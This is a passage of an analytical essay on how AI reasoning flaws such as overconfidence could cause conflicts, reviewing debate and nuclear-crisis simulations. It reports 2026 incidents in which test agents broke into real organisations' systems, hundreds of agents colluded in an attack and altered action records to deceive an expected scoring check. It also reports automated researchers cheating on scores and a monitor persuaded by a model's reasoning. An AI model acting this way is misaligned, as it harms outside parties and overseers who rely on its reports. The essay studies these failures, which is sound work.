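Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but argues that the stakes justify more thought. Overall, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict, although he finds many of the usual arguments for this unconvincing. One of his reasons is that fair demands are less risky than aggressive ones, because a wider range of agents will accept them. He also expects agents to adopt bargaining methods that make failed negotiations less damaging, unless hasty commitments by AI systems or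 people have already ruled those methods out.

An experiment with people gives some support to this optimism. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, asked pairs of people to divide 12 euros. One person proposed a split, and if the pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first irrevocably commit to refusing anything below a chosen amount. A purely selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros, since the proposer would then get 2 euros with or without a deal. Responders instead committed to demanding roughly half the money.

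In another version, both people could commit at the same time, so they risked making incompatible demands. Their commitments clustered even more tightly around an equal split. In the later rounds of both versions, the pairs wasted almost none of the available money, while pairs who couldn't commit in advance kept losing a significant amount through rejected offers.

The participants had several advantages that AI systems might lack. They played repeatedly against different partners, so they could learn from failures that cost only a few euros. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity help explain the results, and an AI system might have neither. The participants were also dividing money, which made an equal split an obvious agreement. In the dispute over computing capacity, where B could use only 50 of the 100 units, two sensible ideas of fairness supported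 different splits.

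## Do today's AI systems misjudge rivals, their own chances and their situation?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to overrate their chances against an opponent. They also sometimes misread what an opponent will do next, or fail to recognise that they are acting in the real world. Researchers have observed these errors in staged debates, in simulated nuclear crises and, in 2026, in tests that turned into attacks on real organisations. Some of these errors are not misperceptions, since a model may have been misinformed or made a sensible guess that turned out badly.

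### Overconfidence in debates

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates between ten large language models (LLMs) on six policy questions. Each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, it privately stated its chance of winning from 0 to 100, which the researchers told it to treat as a bet in dollars. Both sides wrote their openings at the same time, so they placed their first bets before seeing any opposing argument. In later rounds, each side could read the speeches from earlier rounds but not the one its opponent was writing.

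In three further sets of 60 debates, each model faced a copy of itself. In one set, the models were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another, each side could see the other's bets.

| Debate | Average bet after opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates in which both sides ended above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
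| Copies told that the odds were even | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Copies that saw each other's bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

Only one side can win a debate, so accurate bets would average 50. The rise in confidence from round to round is also a sign of bad reasoning. A debater that reasons well will grow more confident in some debates and less in others, but it can't expect to grow more confident on average. If it expected that, it should have been more confident from the start.

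Prasad and Nguyen call it mathematically impossible for both sides to be likely winners, which is true of the real odds. But two sides that reason well can both expect to win a particular debate, because each has read its own latest speech and not its opponent's. This private information doesn't explain the averages, though, because it would raise some bets and lower others, leaving the average at 50.

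The debates with visible bets come closest to the conditions of Aumann's theorem, under which rational agents who know each other's estimates cannot keep disagreeing. A model that saw a copy of itself betting heavily on the other side had good reason to lower its estimate, yet confidence rose almost as much as when the bets were secret. The models may have discounted the visible bets as bluffs, and Prasad and Nguyen found differences between what models wrote privately and what they bet.

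The copies' opening average of 64% is close to the 65% chance of winning that two overconfident agents each gave themselves in the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100. In that dispute, fighting cost each agent 10, so two agents that both put their chances at 83.3% would each demand at least 73 and would fight. Models told that the odds were even remained overconfident, with a closing average of 57.1%. Two agents with that estimate would each accept about 47 and could make a deal, so in this example the reminder would prevent the fight.

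Overconfidence varied between models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave itself an average chance of 43% before debating a copy of itself. When OpenAI's o3-mini was told that the odds were even, its opening estimate was exactly 50% every time. Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that larger models, or models trained to reason at length, judged their chances better. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident. They put their chances at 65% on average, but their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

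Newer models have replaced the ones in this experiment, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. Each model had also just written a speech arguing that its side was right, which may have encouraged high bets.

### Forecasting a rival in a nuclear crisis

Simulated crises test whether models can predict an opponent that is trying to beat them. Rivera and colleagues reported in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Both studies used models that are long out of date.

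In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. In each game, two models played the leaders of fictional nuclear powers. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The two models moved simultaneously.

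The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The more aggressive side usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Games could last up to 40 turns, but in 12 of them the scenario set an earlier deadline.

Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with something one to three steps more extreme. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. A rival that took it for a deliberate attack was mistaken but hadn't necessarily reasoned badly, because a deliberate attack would have looked the same.

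To score the forecasts, Payne gave each option a value that the models could not see. Major conventional operations counted as 80, the first use of tactical nuclear weapons as 450 and all-out nuclear war as 1,000. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

The models erred in different directions. GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals' aggression by an average of 43 points. Gemini expected about 55 points more aggression than it met, which resembles the tendency to overestimate hostility that Jervis found in states. Claude's average error in either direction was only 6 points. Payne also reports that when models underestimated a rival, they did so by 135 to 179 points on average. These averages can't show a general bias towards optimism, because they leave out every forecast that was too high.

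Some of the worst forecasts came near a deadline, when GPT-5.2 abandoned its usual restraint.

| Forecaster and scenario | Forecast of GPT-5.2's move | What GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, resource competition | Major conventional operations | Tactical nuclear use |
| Claude, military standoff | Nuclear demonstration | Threat of strategic nuclear attack |
| Gemini, regime survival | Maximum conventional effort | Expanded nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war |
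| Gemini, fear of a first strike | Nuclear threat | Final nuclear warning, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war |

In the standoff, Claude was close to total victory on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's failure to act on an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. In the first-strike game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. Payne concludes that the models noticed the danger but did not adjust their forecasts.

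That may be right, but a few badly wrong forecasts are not enough to show it. Suppose a rival facing defeat holds back four times in five and strikes once in five. A forecaster that has to pick a single move should predict that the rival will hold back, and it will be wrong one time in five even if it reasons perfectly. The models rated their confidence as high, medium or low but gave no probabilities, so nobody can check whether they gave enough weight to the chance of a strike.

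An error that persists despite repeated evidence is a better sign of misperception. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but it went further than announced in 70% of its actions in the middle of the scale and 60% of those near the top. Its rivals could see this record but did not adapt to it. GPT-5.2 attributed the mismatch to "poor self-calibration", whereas Payne thinks Claude deliberately exceeded its signals. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 kept expecting restraint and lost all four it played against other models.

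### What drove the escalation?

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Misjudgement is a poor explanation for much of this, because the rules rewarded escalation. Payne says territory stands for any advantage that one side can gain only at the other's expense. Such a contest has no bargaining range, meaning no settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. A model that cared only about the result could therefore escalate without making a mistake.

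The deadline games fit this explanation. GPT-5.2's most extreme action in a typical game rose from 175 points without a deadline to 900 with one. A side that is about to lose anyway risks little by gambling. Against other models, GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline and none of its four without one. But the deadlines came with different stories and stakes, and Payne acknowledges that this makes it impossible to isolate their effect.

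The models' preferences also mattered. In roughly 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models thought any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the scoring, a small concession gave up ground without ending the crisis.

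GPT-5.2 often tried to limit its attacks to military targets, and accidents caused the two all-out wars attributed to it. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training that rewards answers people approve of, but he says he can't prove this from outside OpenAI.

The instructions may also have contributed. They described one leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and they told that leader's opponent to expect a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. A model that believed this would overestimate a cautious rival's tolerance for risk even if it reasoned well. In one game, Claude justified a strategic nuclear threat partly by citing the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again.

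Payne replies that each model played both roles and that the same descriptions produced very different behaviour. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using nuclear weapons, while two copies of Claude used them by the fourth turn and their game ended in seven. This is good evidence that the models differ, but the instructions could still have made all of them more aggressive.

In one game, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalating further, and that its analytical approach might make it overconfident. It still threatened strategic nuclear attack on the same turn. Recognising a possible flaw did not lead it to choose differently, at least in that game.

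### Settling early on one interpretation

A model can also misjudge a rival by settling on an explanation too early and interpreting later events in light of it. The June 2026 paper *When Agents Commit Too Soon* looked for signs in language models' internal activity that they had settled early. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-70B answered questions that required facts from several documents, alternating between reasoning and looking things up. The researchers ran each question repeatedly and compared the model's internal states at the fourth step across runs.

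When the model's internal states were already alike, it tended to behave consistently for the rest of the task. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the variation in consistency. On a second set of questions, the magnitude was 0.83, or about 69% of the variation. Two other models showed the same pattern.

But the internal states were just as similar when the model settled on a wrong answer as on a right one. Instructions designed to counter the problem reduced the variation in the model's behaviour by 28% without making its answers more accurate.

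This matters if someone tries to catch errors by asking many copies of a system the same question. Suppose eleven analysts independently judge whether a rival's troop movements are the start of an attack, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority will be right about 92% of the time. If the analysts are instead copies of one model that all settle on the same interpretation, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, and their agreement may make the answer look far more certain than it is.

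The experiment tested models from 2024 on factual questions with no opponent. It measured when a model settled on an answer, but settling early is not a flaw if the evidence is already clear. The results cannot show how often a model would keep a false belief about a rival.

### Taking real targets for part of a test

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company found the incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment.

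The models therefore began with false information from a source they had good reason to trust, and tests of this kind often contain realistic details. Their initial mistake was not a misperception. Their responses to contrary evidence are more revealing, and these differed between the three models.

In all four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was attacking a real company's systems, but that never made it stop. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks this assumption generally explains why the model kept going. If so, Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real but misjudged whether it had permission to attack it.

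Claude Mythos 5 is the clearest case of flawed reasoning about its own situation. Early on, it wrote that its plan would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, and that this would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. It did not recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, and it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. Both were weak evidence, because a model learns from text written before its release and should expect to meet later dates and unfamiliar organisations in the real world.

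Mythos 5 never revisited the question. When outsiders' automated systems reacted to its actions, it mistook them for actors in the exercise. Its malware ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company it had not known existed.

Better beliefs might not have been enough to stop Mythos 5. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and then sees evidence that is ten times as likely to appear in the real world. It should still be about 91% sure that it is in a simulation. But the remaining 9% chance that it is attacking a real company is enough reason to stop if the harm would be more than about ten times the benefit of finishing the test. Anthropic says Mythos 5 went further than it should have, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

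The third model, an internal research version, also believed for most of its run that its targets were simulated. It stopped on its own when it found that the system it had entered was unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic notes that this model was the newest of the three, but cautions against drawing conclusions from isolated incidents that were not part of a controlled comparison. The account is Anthropic's own, although the company was arranging an outside review when it published the report.

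### A false belief shared by hundreds of agents

OpenAI's agents made a different kind of mistake in the same month, when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the agents' beliefs from about 1,300 records of their work. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another research organisation.

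The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and many had tasks that could not be completed in the required way. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of these joined the attack. They did not think Hugging Face was part of their test. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but took part because they thought it would help the group.

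The agents misjudged how OpenAI would score them. They had worked out the answers that the scoring program would accept, but they believed it would also check how they had found those answers and fail any agent that had not used the required method. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting those answers. Instead, hundreds of them looked for ways to deceive the check they expected, and the attack began largely as a search for information about how the scoring worked.

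This false belief led to harm, but it was not obviously a misperception, because an agent that reasoned perfectly could have held it too. The agents had been told in their instructions that they would fail if they used another method, and the published description of the test gave them reason to expect a check. Like B's hidden forces in the earlier example, the true scoring method was unknown to the agents.

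Other beliefs look less sound. Many agents tried to alter the record of their actions but didn't try to hide their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full record could also have read. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that earlier training may have taught them not to worry about their reasoning being read. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems also ran the targets of its test, though it had already written that the two were probably separate. It may just have been trying something it thought unlikely to work, and METR could not determine whether it had good reasons.

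The agents also misread one another, even though they were mostly copies of the same unreleased model and broadly shared a goal. One accidentally used another's name and set off an action it had not intended. Another proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and took the silence as consent. When a third found that someone had changed a shared piece of work, it concluded that a "reckless or malign" agent was responsible. METR presents this as a failure of coordination and does not establish why the other agent made the change. Such a suspicion would be more dangerous between rivals, who would have more reason to believe it and to retaliate.

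Copying can also spread a mistake. The earlier risk calculations mostly assumed independent errors, but these agents came from nearly identical systems and read each other's messages, so their mistaken beliefs about the scoring were not independent.

METR's findings are uncertain. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied on AI agents to read most of the records. They found those agents unreliable and suspected that they described the attackers too charitably. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that any removals important to its conclusions are disclosed in the text.

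### From tests to conflicts between powerful systems

The 2026 incidents are evidence that capable systems can act on false beliefs for hours or days and do real damage. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its disclosure had not noticed the intrusions. But none of the incidents was a conflict between rivals. The organisations had no dispute with the agents, and no agent turned down a settlement, so we can't infer from these incidents how often such beliefs would turn a confrontation into a damaging conflict.

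The simulated crises have the opposite weakness, because they had rivals but no real consequences. Models playing the leaders of fictional countries may have used nuclear weapons more freely than they would in a real crisis. That is reassuring only if models can tell a real crisis from an exercise, and Mythos 5 mistook the real world for an exercise. Suppose a system uses extreme force in 20% of the crises it believes are exercises and never in those it believes are real. If it mistakes 5% of real crises for exercises, it will use extreme force in 1% of real crises. Over 100 real crises, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once.

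The amount of overconfidence in the debates is unlikely to carry over exactly to real confrontations. An army or a company could give its system records of past forecasts and separate programs for calculating the odds, and in the debates, stating the odds once removed most of the error. But that error was easy to correct because copies of one model have even chances by design. In a real confrontation between different systems, nobody would know the correct odds to give them.

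The debating models also lost nothing by betting too much. According to the argument from self-improvement, agents will correct their overconfidence when it makes them lose something they want and they can change how they reason. Neither condition held in the debates, so the results show that some language models are overconfident, but not whether a more autonomous system would correct this.

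## How quickly are reasoning flaws being removed, and what might preserve them?

AI developers have sharply reduced at least one reasoning flaw in little more than a year, and AI agents can now correct several others in small models within days. Developers can test for these flaws easily and often. Testing how well a system judges a rival is much harder, and competition may even reward some misjudgements. The speed of correction matters because, in the exposure model, errors that take twice as long to disappear cause twice as many mistaken conflicts.

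### Systematic errors and random ones

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes overall, but its systematic mistakes may not shrink at the same rate as its random ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by putting the same question to a model many times, usually at least 30. If the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, the error is bias. If its answers scatter, the error is variance. Together they make up the whole error:

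error = bias² + variance.

Reasoning flaws such as overconfidence are systematic by definition, and random errors are much less likely to cause fights. In the earlier dispute, where the odds were even and a fight cost each side 10, A and B couldn't make a deal if their estimates of their own chances added up to more than 1.2. If each always overrates itself by 15 percentage points, they fight every time. If their errors are instead independent and random, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average squared error is the same, but they fight only about 17% of the time. If each averaged ten separate estimates, that would fall to about once in 700 disputes, but averaging wouldn't help agents that always overrate themselves.

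Hägele and colleagues found the same thing when they averaged a model's answers to difficult science questions. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, but bias did not change.

The researchers also compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on general-knowledge questions. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the remaining errors were more consistent in larger models. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so the remaining errors became more erratic, although this trend was noisy. When the researchers trained small networks to imitate a simple search procedure, bias again fell faster than variance as network size increased.

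This is mildly reassuring about conflict, because on hard problems, making models larger seems to remove the more dangerous kind of error, bias, first. But every question had a known right answer that the developers could train the models towards. Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate where the training objective is wrong. Nobody knows the true odds of a war that hasn't happened, so a developer might have to train a system on human judgements of military strength. A system that learned those judgements perfectly would also learn any overconfidence in them.

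The results don't show how quickly reasoning flaws are being removed either, because they compare models of different sizes within a family, not successive releases. Newer models have also replaced all the ones tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini.

### A flaw measured across successive models

Anthropic has tracked one flaw across releases. When it re-examined the 2026 break-ins, it decided that its first account had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now thinks the models showed "biased reasoning", reading the evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing.

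In one check, fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 looked at the outputs from the original's break-in one at a time, without the work that had led up to them. The copies were much more likely than the original to read the outputs as signs of a real system. This suggests that the original could interpret the evidence correctly but did worse when it had a task to finish. The comparison is imperfect because the copies presumably also lacked the false instruction that there was no internet access.

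Anthropic then built 12 simulated scenarios and ran each of 11 models through every scenario five times. Another model graded the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

| Model | Average score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Seven models, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4.8 | about 4.5 to 5.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 2.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 1.7 |
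| Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 1.6 |

The improvement is large but not steady. The first seven models barely differ, and Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview. Capability and sound judgement evidently don't always rise together. Anthropic had not been tracking this flaw while it trained the models, so the improvement seems to be a side effect of other changes. The company found no single cause for the flaw, though more alignment training reduced it.

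The scores may make the newest models look better than they are. Anthropic chose scenarios that had led Mythos 5 and other models to reason in a biased way, and later models have an advantage on tests chosen because earlier models failed them. Milder forms of the flaw also persisted in training. For both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, an automated classifier flagged about 2.5% of training episodes early on and about the same share at the end. These rates are hard to compare between models because their training tasks differ, and Anthropic isn't sure how closely the mild forms relate to the severe ones.

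Newer models also seem better at recognising the flaw when asked about it. Anthropic stopped the break-in transcripts just after key decisions and asked each model whether the reasoning so far was biased. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 said yes almost every time, while Mythos 5, judging its own transcript, said yes about 23% of the time. But the newer models were judging another model's decisions, which may be easier than judging their own.

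Opus 4.7 readily found its error once it was asked the right question. When Anthropic asked whether it had permission to attack the real company, it said yes in 75% of samples. When Anthropic then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that the permission did not extend that far. It had almost never raised the question in its original reasoning, and an agent in a confrontation may have nobody else to raise it.

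### AI systems that correct other AI systems

A system doesn't need to notice its own flaws if another system can find and remove them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this job to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten failures, one at a time: giving in to a user's mistaken belief, obeying disguised harmful requests, following instructions hidden in data, seeking power, lying under pressure, making claims that a source doesn't support, social bias, revealing private information, exploiting a flawed measure of success, and concealing uncertainty.

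For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions. The researchers measured how much of the gap each method closed between the original model's score and a perfect score, and rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability.

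The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved performance on a test the agents had not been working on. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers closed 20%. This comparison favours the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The 28 researchers who contributed ideas also couldn't revise them after seeing results. Even so, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so developers can afford many more attempts by agents.

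Of the ten failures, concealing uncertainty is the closest to a strategic misjudgement. A model with this failure answers confidently when it should express uncertainty. One of the tests checks calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. AI agents can therefore already reduce something like overconfidence in a small model within days. This is better evidence for rapid correction than a general rise in ability would be.

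But the tests concern questions of fact, and a model could learn not to be overconfident about chemistry while still overrating its chances in a debate. The other failures, such as lying and seeking power, are less closely related to strategic misjudgement. A model that stops doing these things is safer to deal with, but it may be no better at estimating its rival's strength.

Another experiment more closely resembled how an AI system might correct its successor. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. It worked on all ten failures together, and the researchers rejected any solution that made any of the failures significantly worse.

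Two other projects support this. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that, with very little human help, reduced sycophancy, political bias and compliance with one kind of disguised harmful request. Anthropic reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. It also found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so adding more automated researchers may not make their work more trustworthy.

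Corrections can have side effects. In the main experiments of Chen and colleagues, the small models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The correction methods still passed the check on general ability because it had too few test questions to reliably detect drops this small. The agents also cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, usually by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

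Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on fast feedback. They worry that some failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability. Five agents that each take about an hour and a half per attempt can make 150 attempts in two days. If judging each attempt required a three-day simulated crisis, the same number would take three months.

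### When overconfidence pays

Omohundro argued that competition pushes agents towards rationality, but it can also push them away from it. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models a population in which individuals meet in pairs and may claim a resource. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger takes the resource. Each individual makes a random error in judging its rival's strength, and claims the resource whenever it believes itself stronger. An overconfident individual also adds a fixed amount to its estimate of its own strength. Individuals who do well multiply, or others copy them.

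Suppose an agent's estimate of its rival's strength is either 10 points too high or too low, with equal probability, and an overconfident agent also overrates its own strength by 10 points. If agent A faces a rival that judges its own strength accurately, overconfidence changes A's results only in close contests. The table gives A's average gain from a prize worth 100 in three equally common situations.

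| A's true position | Accurate A, fight costs 20 | Overconfident A, fight costs 20 | Accurate A, fight costs 80 | Overconfident A, fight costs 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points stronger | 45 | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| 5 points weaker | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 points weaker | 0 | −10 | 0 | −40 |
| Average | 21.7 | 33.3 | 11.7 | 8.3 |

When A is slightly stronger and judges its own strength accurately, it backs away half the time from a contest it would have won. Overconfidence corrects this, but it also makes A claim some prizes it is sure to lose. The benefit outweighs the harm if the prize is worth more than 1.5 times the cost of a fight. Johnson and Fowler find the same threshold in the simpler version of their model, and above it a stable population consists entirely of overconfident individuals.

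In a version of the model with errors of varying size, selection favours overconfidence when the prize is worth more than about 0.7 times the damage a fight does to each side, and underconfidence when it is worth less. Accurate self-assessment is stable only exactly at that threshold. The favoured bias also grows with uncertainty about rivals. Johnson and Fowler therefore expect extreme overconfidence in unfamiliar contests over valuable prizes, and "unfamiliar contests over valuable prizes" is a fair description of the first serious disputes between advanced AI systems.

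However, the individuals in this model claim whatever they think they can win, without calculating what the claim is worth. An agent that calculated its expected gain could be just as bold without overestimating its strength. In the example, A would do better to claim even when it looks slightly weaker, because its rival often backs down. Competition rewards boldness, and overconfidence is a simple way to produce it. A self-improving agent might therefore correct its overconfidence and stay bold. Some of the fights would continue, but they would no longer result from misperception.

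The model also leaves out bargaining, so the two sides can't split the resource. A war that could destroy both sides probably does more harm than the prize is worth. If so, competition would favour caution.

The danger comes from agents that learn their habits in low-stakes contests and then take part in high-stakes ones. Johnson and Fowler suggest that this happened to people, whose overconfidence may have helped them in their evolutionary past and now contributes to wars. It could happen to AI systems much faster. If a company keeps whichever negotiating agent wins the most contracts, and failed negotiations do it little harm, it may end up selecting for overconfidence. The flaw would go unnoticed until someone used the same system in a dispute where failure was disastrous.

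### When the judge shares the flaw

An agent with flawed reasoning may fail to repair itself and could even make itself worse. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study how much an imperfect agent could lose by rewriting itself. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and values later rewards less. The value it expects from its choices is never more than a small amount, ε, below the best available.

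Suppose each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that a perfect future is worth at most 10, and let ε be 0.1. Consider a modification that would reduce the agent's rewards to zero from step 45 onwards. By the agent's present valuation, this costs only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097. That is within its margin of error, so it may accept the change. Making its choices a hundred times more precise would rule out that modification, but not one that destroyed all its rewards from step 89. In general, the loss at step t can be as large as

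ε / 0.9^(t−1), up to the maximum of 10.

Tětek and colleagues show that if an agent always chooses the best option by its own beliefs, but those beliefs are slightly wrong, the most it can lose does not grow over time, because it never adopts a self-modification that it expects to make things worse. Overconfidence is an error of belief, so self-modification need not make it worse. But nothing in the model corrects it either, because the agent judges every proposed repair by the same mistaken beliefs.

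These are worst cases, and the model leaves out people who might step in to correct the agent. Tětek and colleagues also don't assume the agent knows it is imperfect. They think this knowledge might not help, because any reasoning about the flaw would be subject to the same error.

Experience may do little to correct a flaw that also affects how an agent interprets that experience. Suppose A wins half its fights but believes it wins 65%, and it dismisses half its defeats as flukes. After 100 fights, it counts 50 victories and 25 defeats, a success rate of 67%. Its record seems to confirm its belief, and another thousand fights would do the same. Something similar already happens on a small scale. In about a tenth of the training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning in Mythos 5, the model explained away a failure, for example by dismissing a failed software test as an unrelated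 glitch.

A second system can catch such errors only if it doesn't adopt them. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, built on Opus 4.8, on the record of the Mythos 5 break-in. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because it too accepted the argument that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. An AI system that inspects a rival or a successor could likewise be persuaded by the other system's reasoning and overlook evidence of a problem in its actions.

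### Rivals that keep changing

Even an agent that interprets its experience honestly may not get the roughly 44 fights it would need to discover that it overrates its chances of winning by 15 percentage points. If its rival's developer releases a new version of the rival after every ten fights, the agent's success rate against any one version has a standard error of about 16 points, which is larger than the overestimate it needs to detect.

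An AI system could combine its results against several versions of a rival, but only by assuming that those versions behave alike. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of research on rational and irrational agents, notes that existing methods for predicting an opponent often depend on restrictive assumptions that require some knowledge of the opponent. A rival that has just changed may no longer fit those assumptions.

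An ideally rational agent with equally little evidence would become less certain, so the flaw is treating an old estimate as still reliable. Rapid change makes that mistake more harmful and removes the evidence that might have exposed it. Two AI systems that improve every few months could each become much better reasoners without ever having an accurate picture of the other.

### Goals changed for advantage

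Some behaviour that looks like a flaw is deliberate. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI system might change its own goals to bargain better. In one of their examples, two agents must split $100 and get nothing if they disagree. If one agent rewrites its goals so that it would hate to receive less than $80, and the other can see this, the other will probably accept $20. If both agents have rewritten their goals this way, they get nothing because no split gives each of them $80.

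Suppose that agents with unaltered goals would split the money equally. An agent then earns more on average by altering its goals if fewer than 60% of the rivals it meets have done the same, because the $80 it gets from each unaltered rival more than makes up for the deals it loses. Ideally rational agents that knew all this could settle at exactly 60% with altered goals, and 36% of their meetings would then end with no deal.

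This isn't a reasoning flaw, because no step requires a mistaken belief. The agent judges the change by its old goals and correctly expects it to serve them. Better reasoning would therefore not prevent the failed deals, just as it doesn't prevent clashes between ideally rational agents in the game of Chicken. The agent reasons badly only if it misjudges its rivals given the evidence it has, for instance by estimating that 40% have changed their goals when the evidence supports 80%.

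Miller and colleagues also qualify the claim that every agent wants to become rational. They accept that an agent would usually gain from becoming rational, but not if others knew it was rational and treated it worse as a result. An agent that rivals know to be reckless may get concessions that a sensible one would not. It might then have good reason to stay reckless, at least while its rivals keep conceding.

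### The slowest correction matters most

The evidence that flaws are being removed quickly is strongest where developers know the right answer and can test thousands of cases, and weakest for rare contests with a changing opponent. None of the studies described here measured how quickly successive models improve at judging a rival's strength, intentions or likely response. The debates and nuclear simulations each tested these judgements in only one set of models. In the debates, larger models seemed no better at them, so this skill may not improve along with other reasoning skills.

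Fast progress on most flaws wouldn't make up for slow progress on one. Suppose AI systems have two serious confrontations a year, and at first 5% turn into mistaken conflicts. Half of these conflicts result from a flaw that is easy to test for, and half from one that is hard to test for. If errors from the first flaw halve every three months and errors from the second halve every four years, the chance of at least one mistaken conflict ever occurring is about 26%, and the second flaw accounts for 94% of the expected conflicts.

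The overall error rate would look much more reassuring, falling by 55% in the first year. Anyone who expected it to keep falling at that pace would put the total risk at about 12%.

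## Can the dangerous period be shortened or made safer?

In the exposure model, the expected number of mistaken conflicts is λq0/r, where λ is the rate of confrontations, q0 is the initial chance that each one goes wrong, and r is how fast that chance falls. Most proposals for reducing the danger try to change one of these quantities or to limit the damage when a conflict happens, and some of them interfere with each other.

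### Getting through it faster

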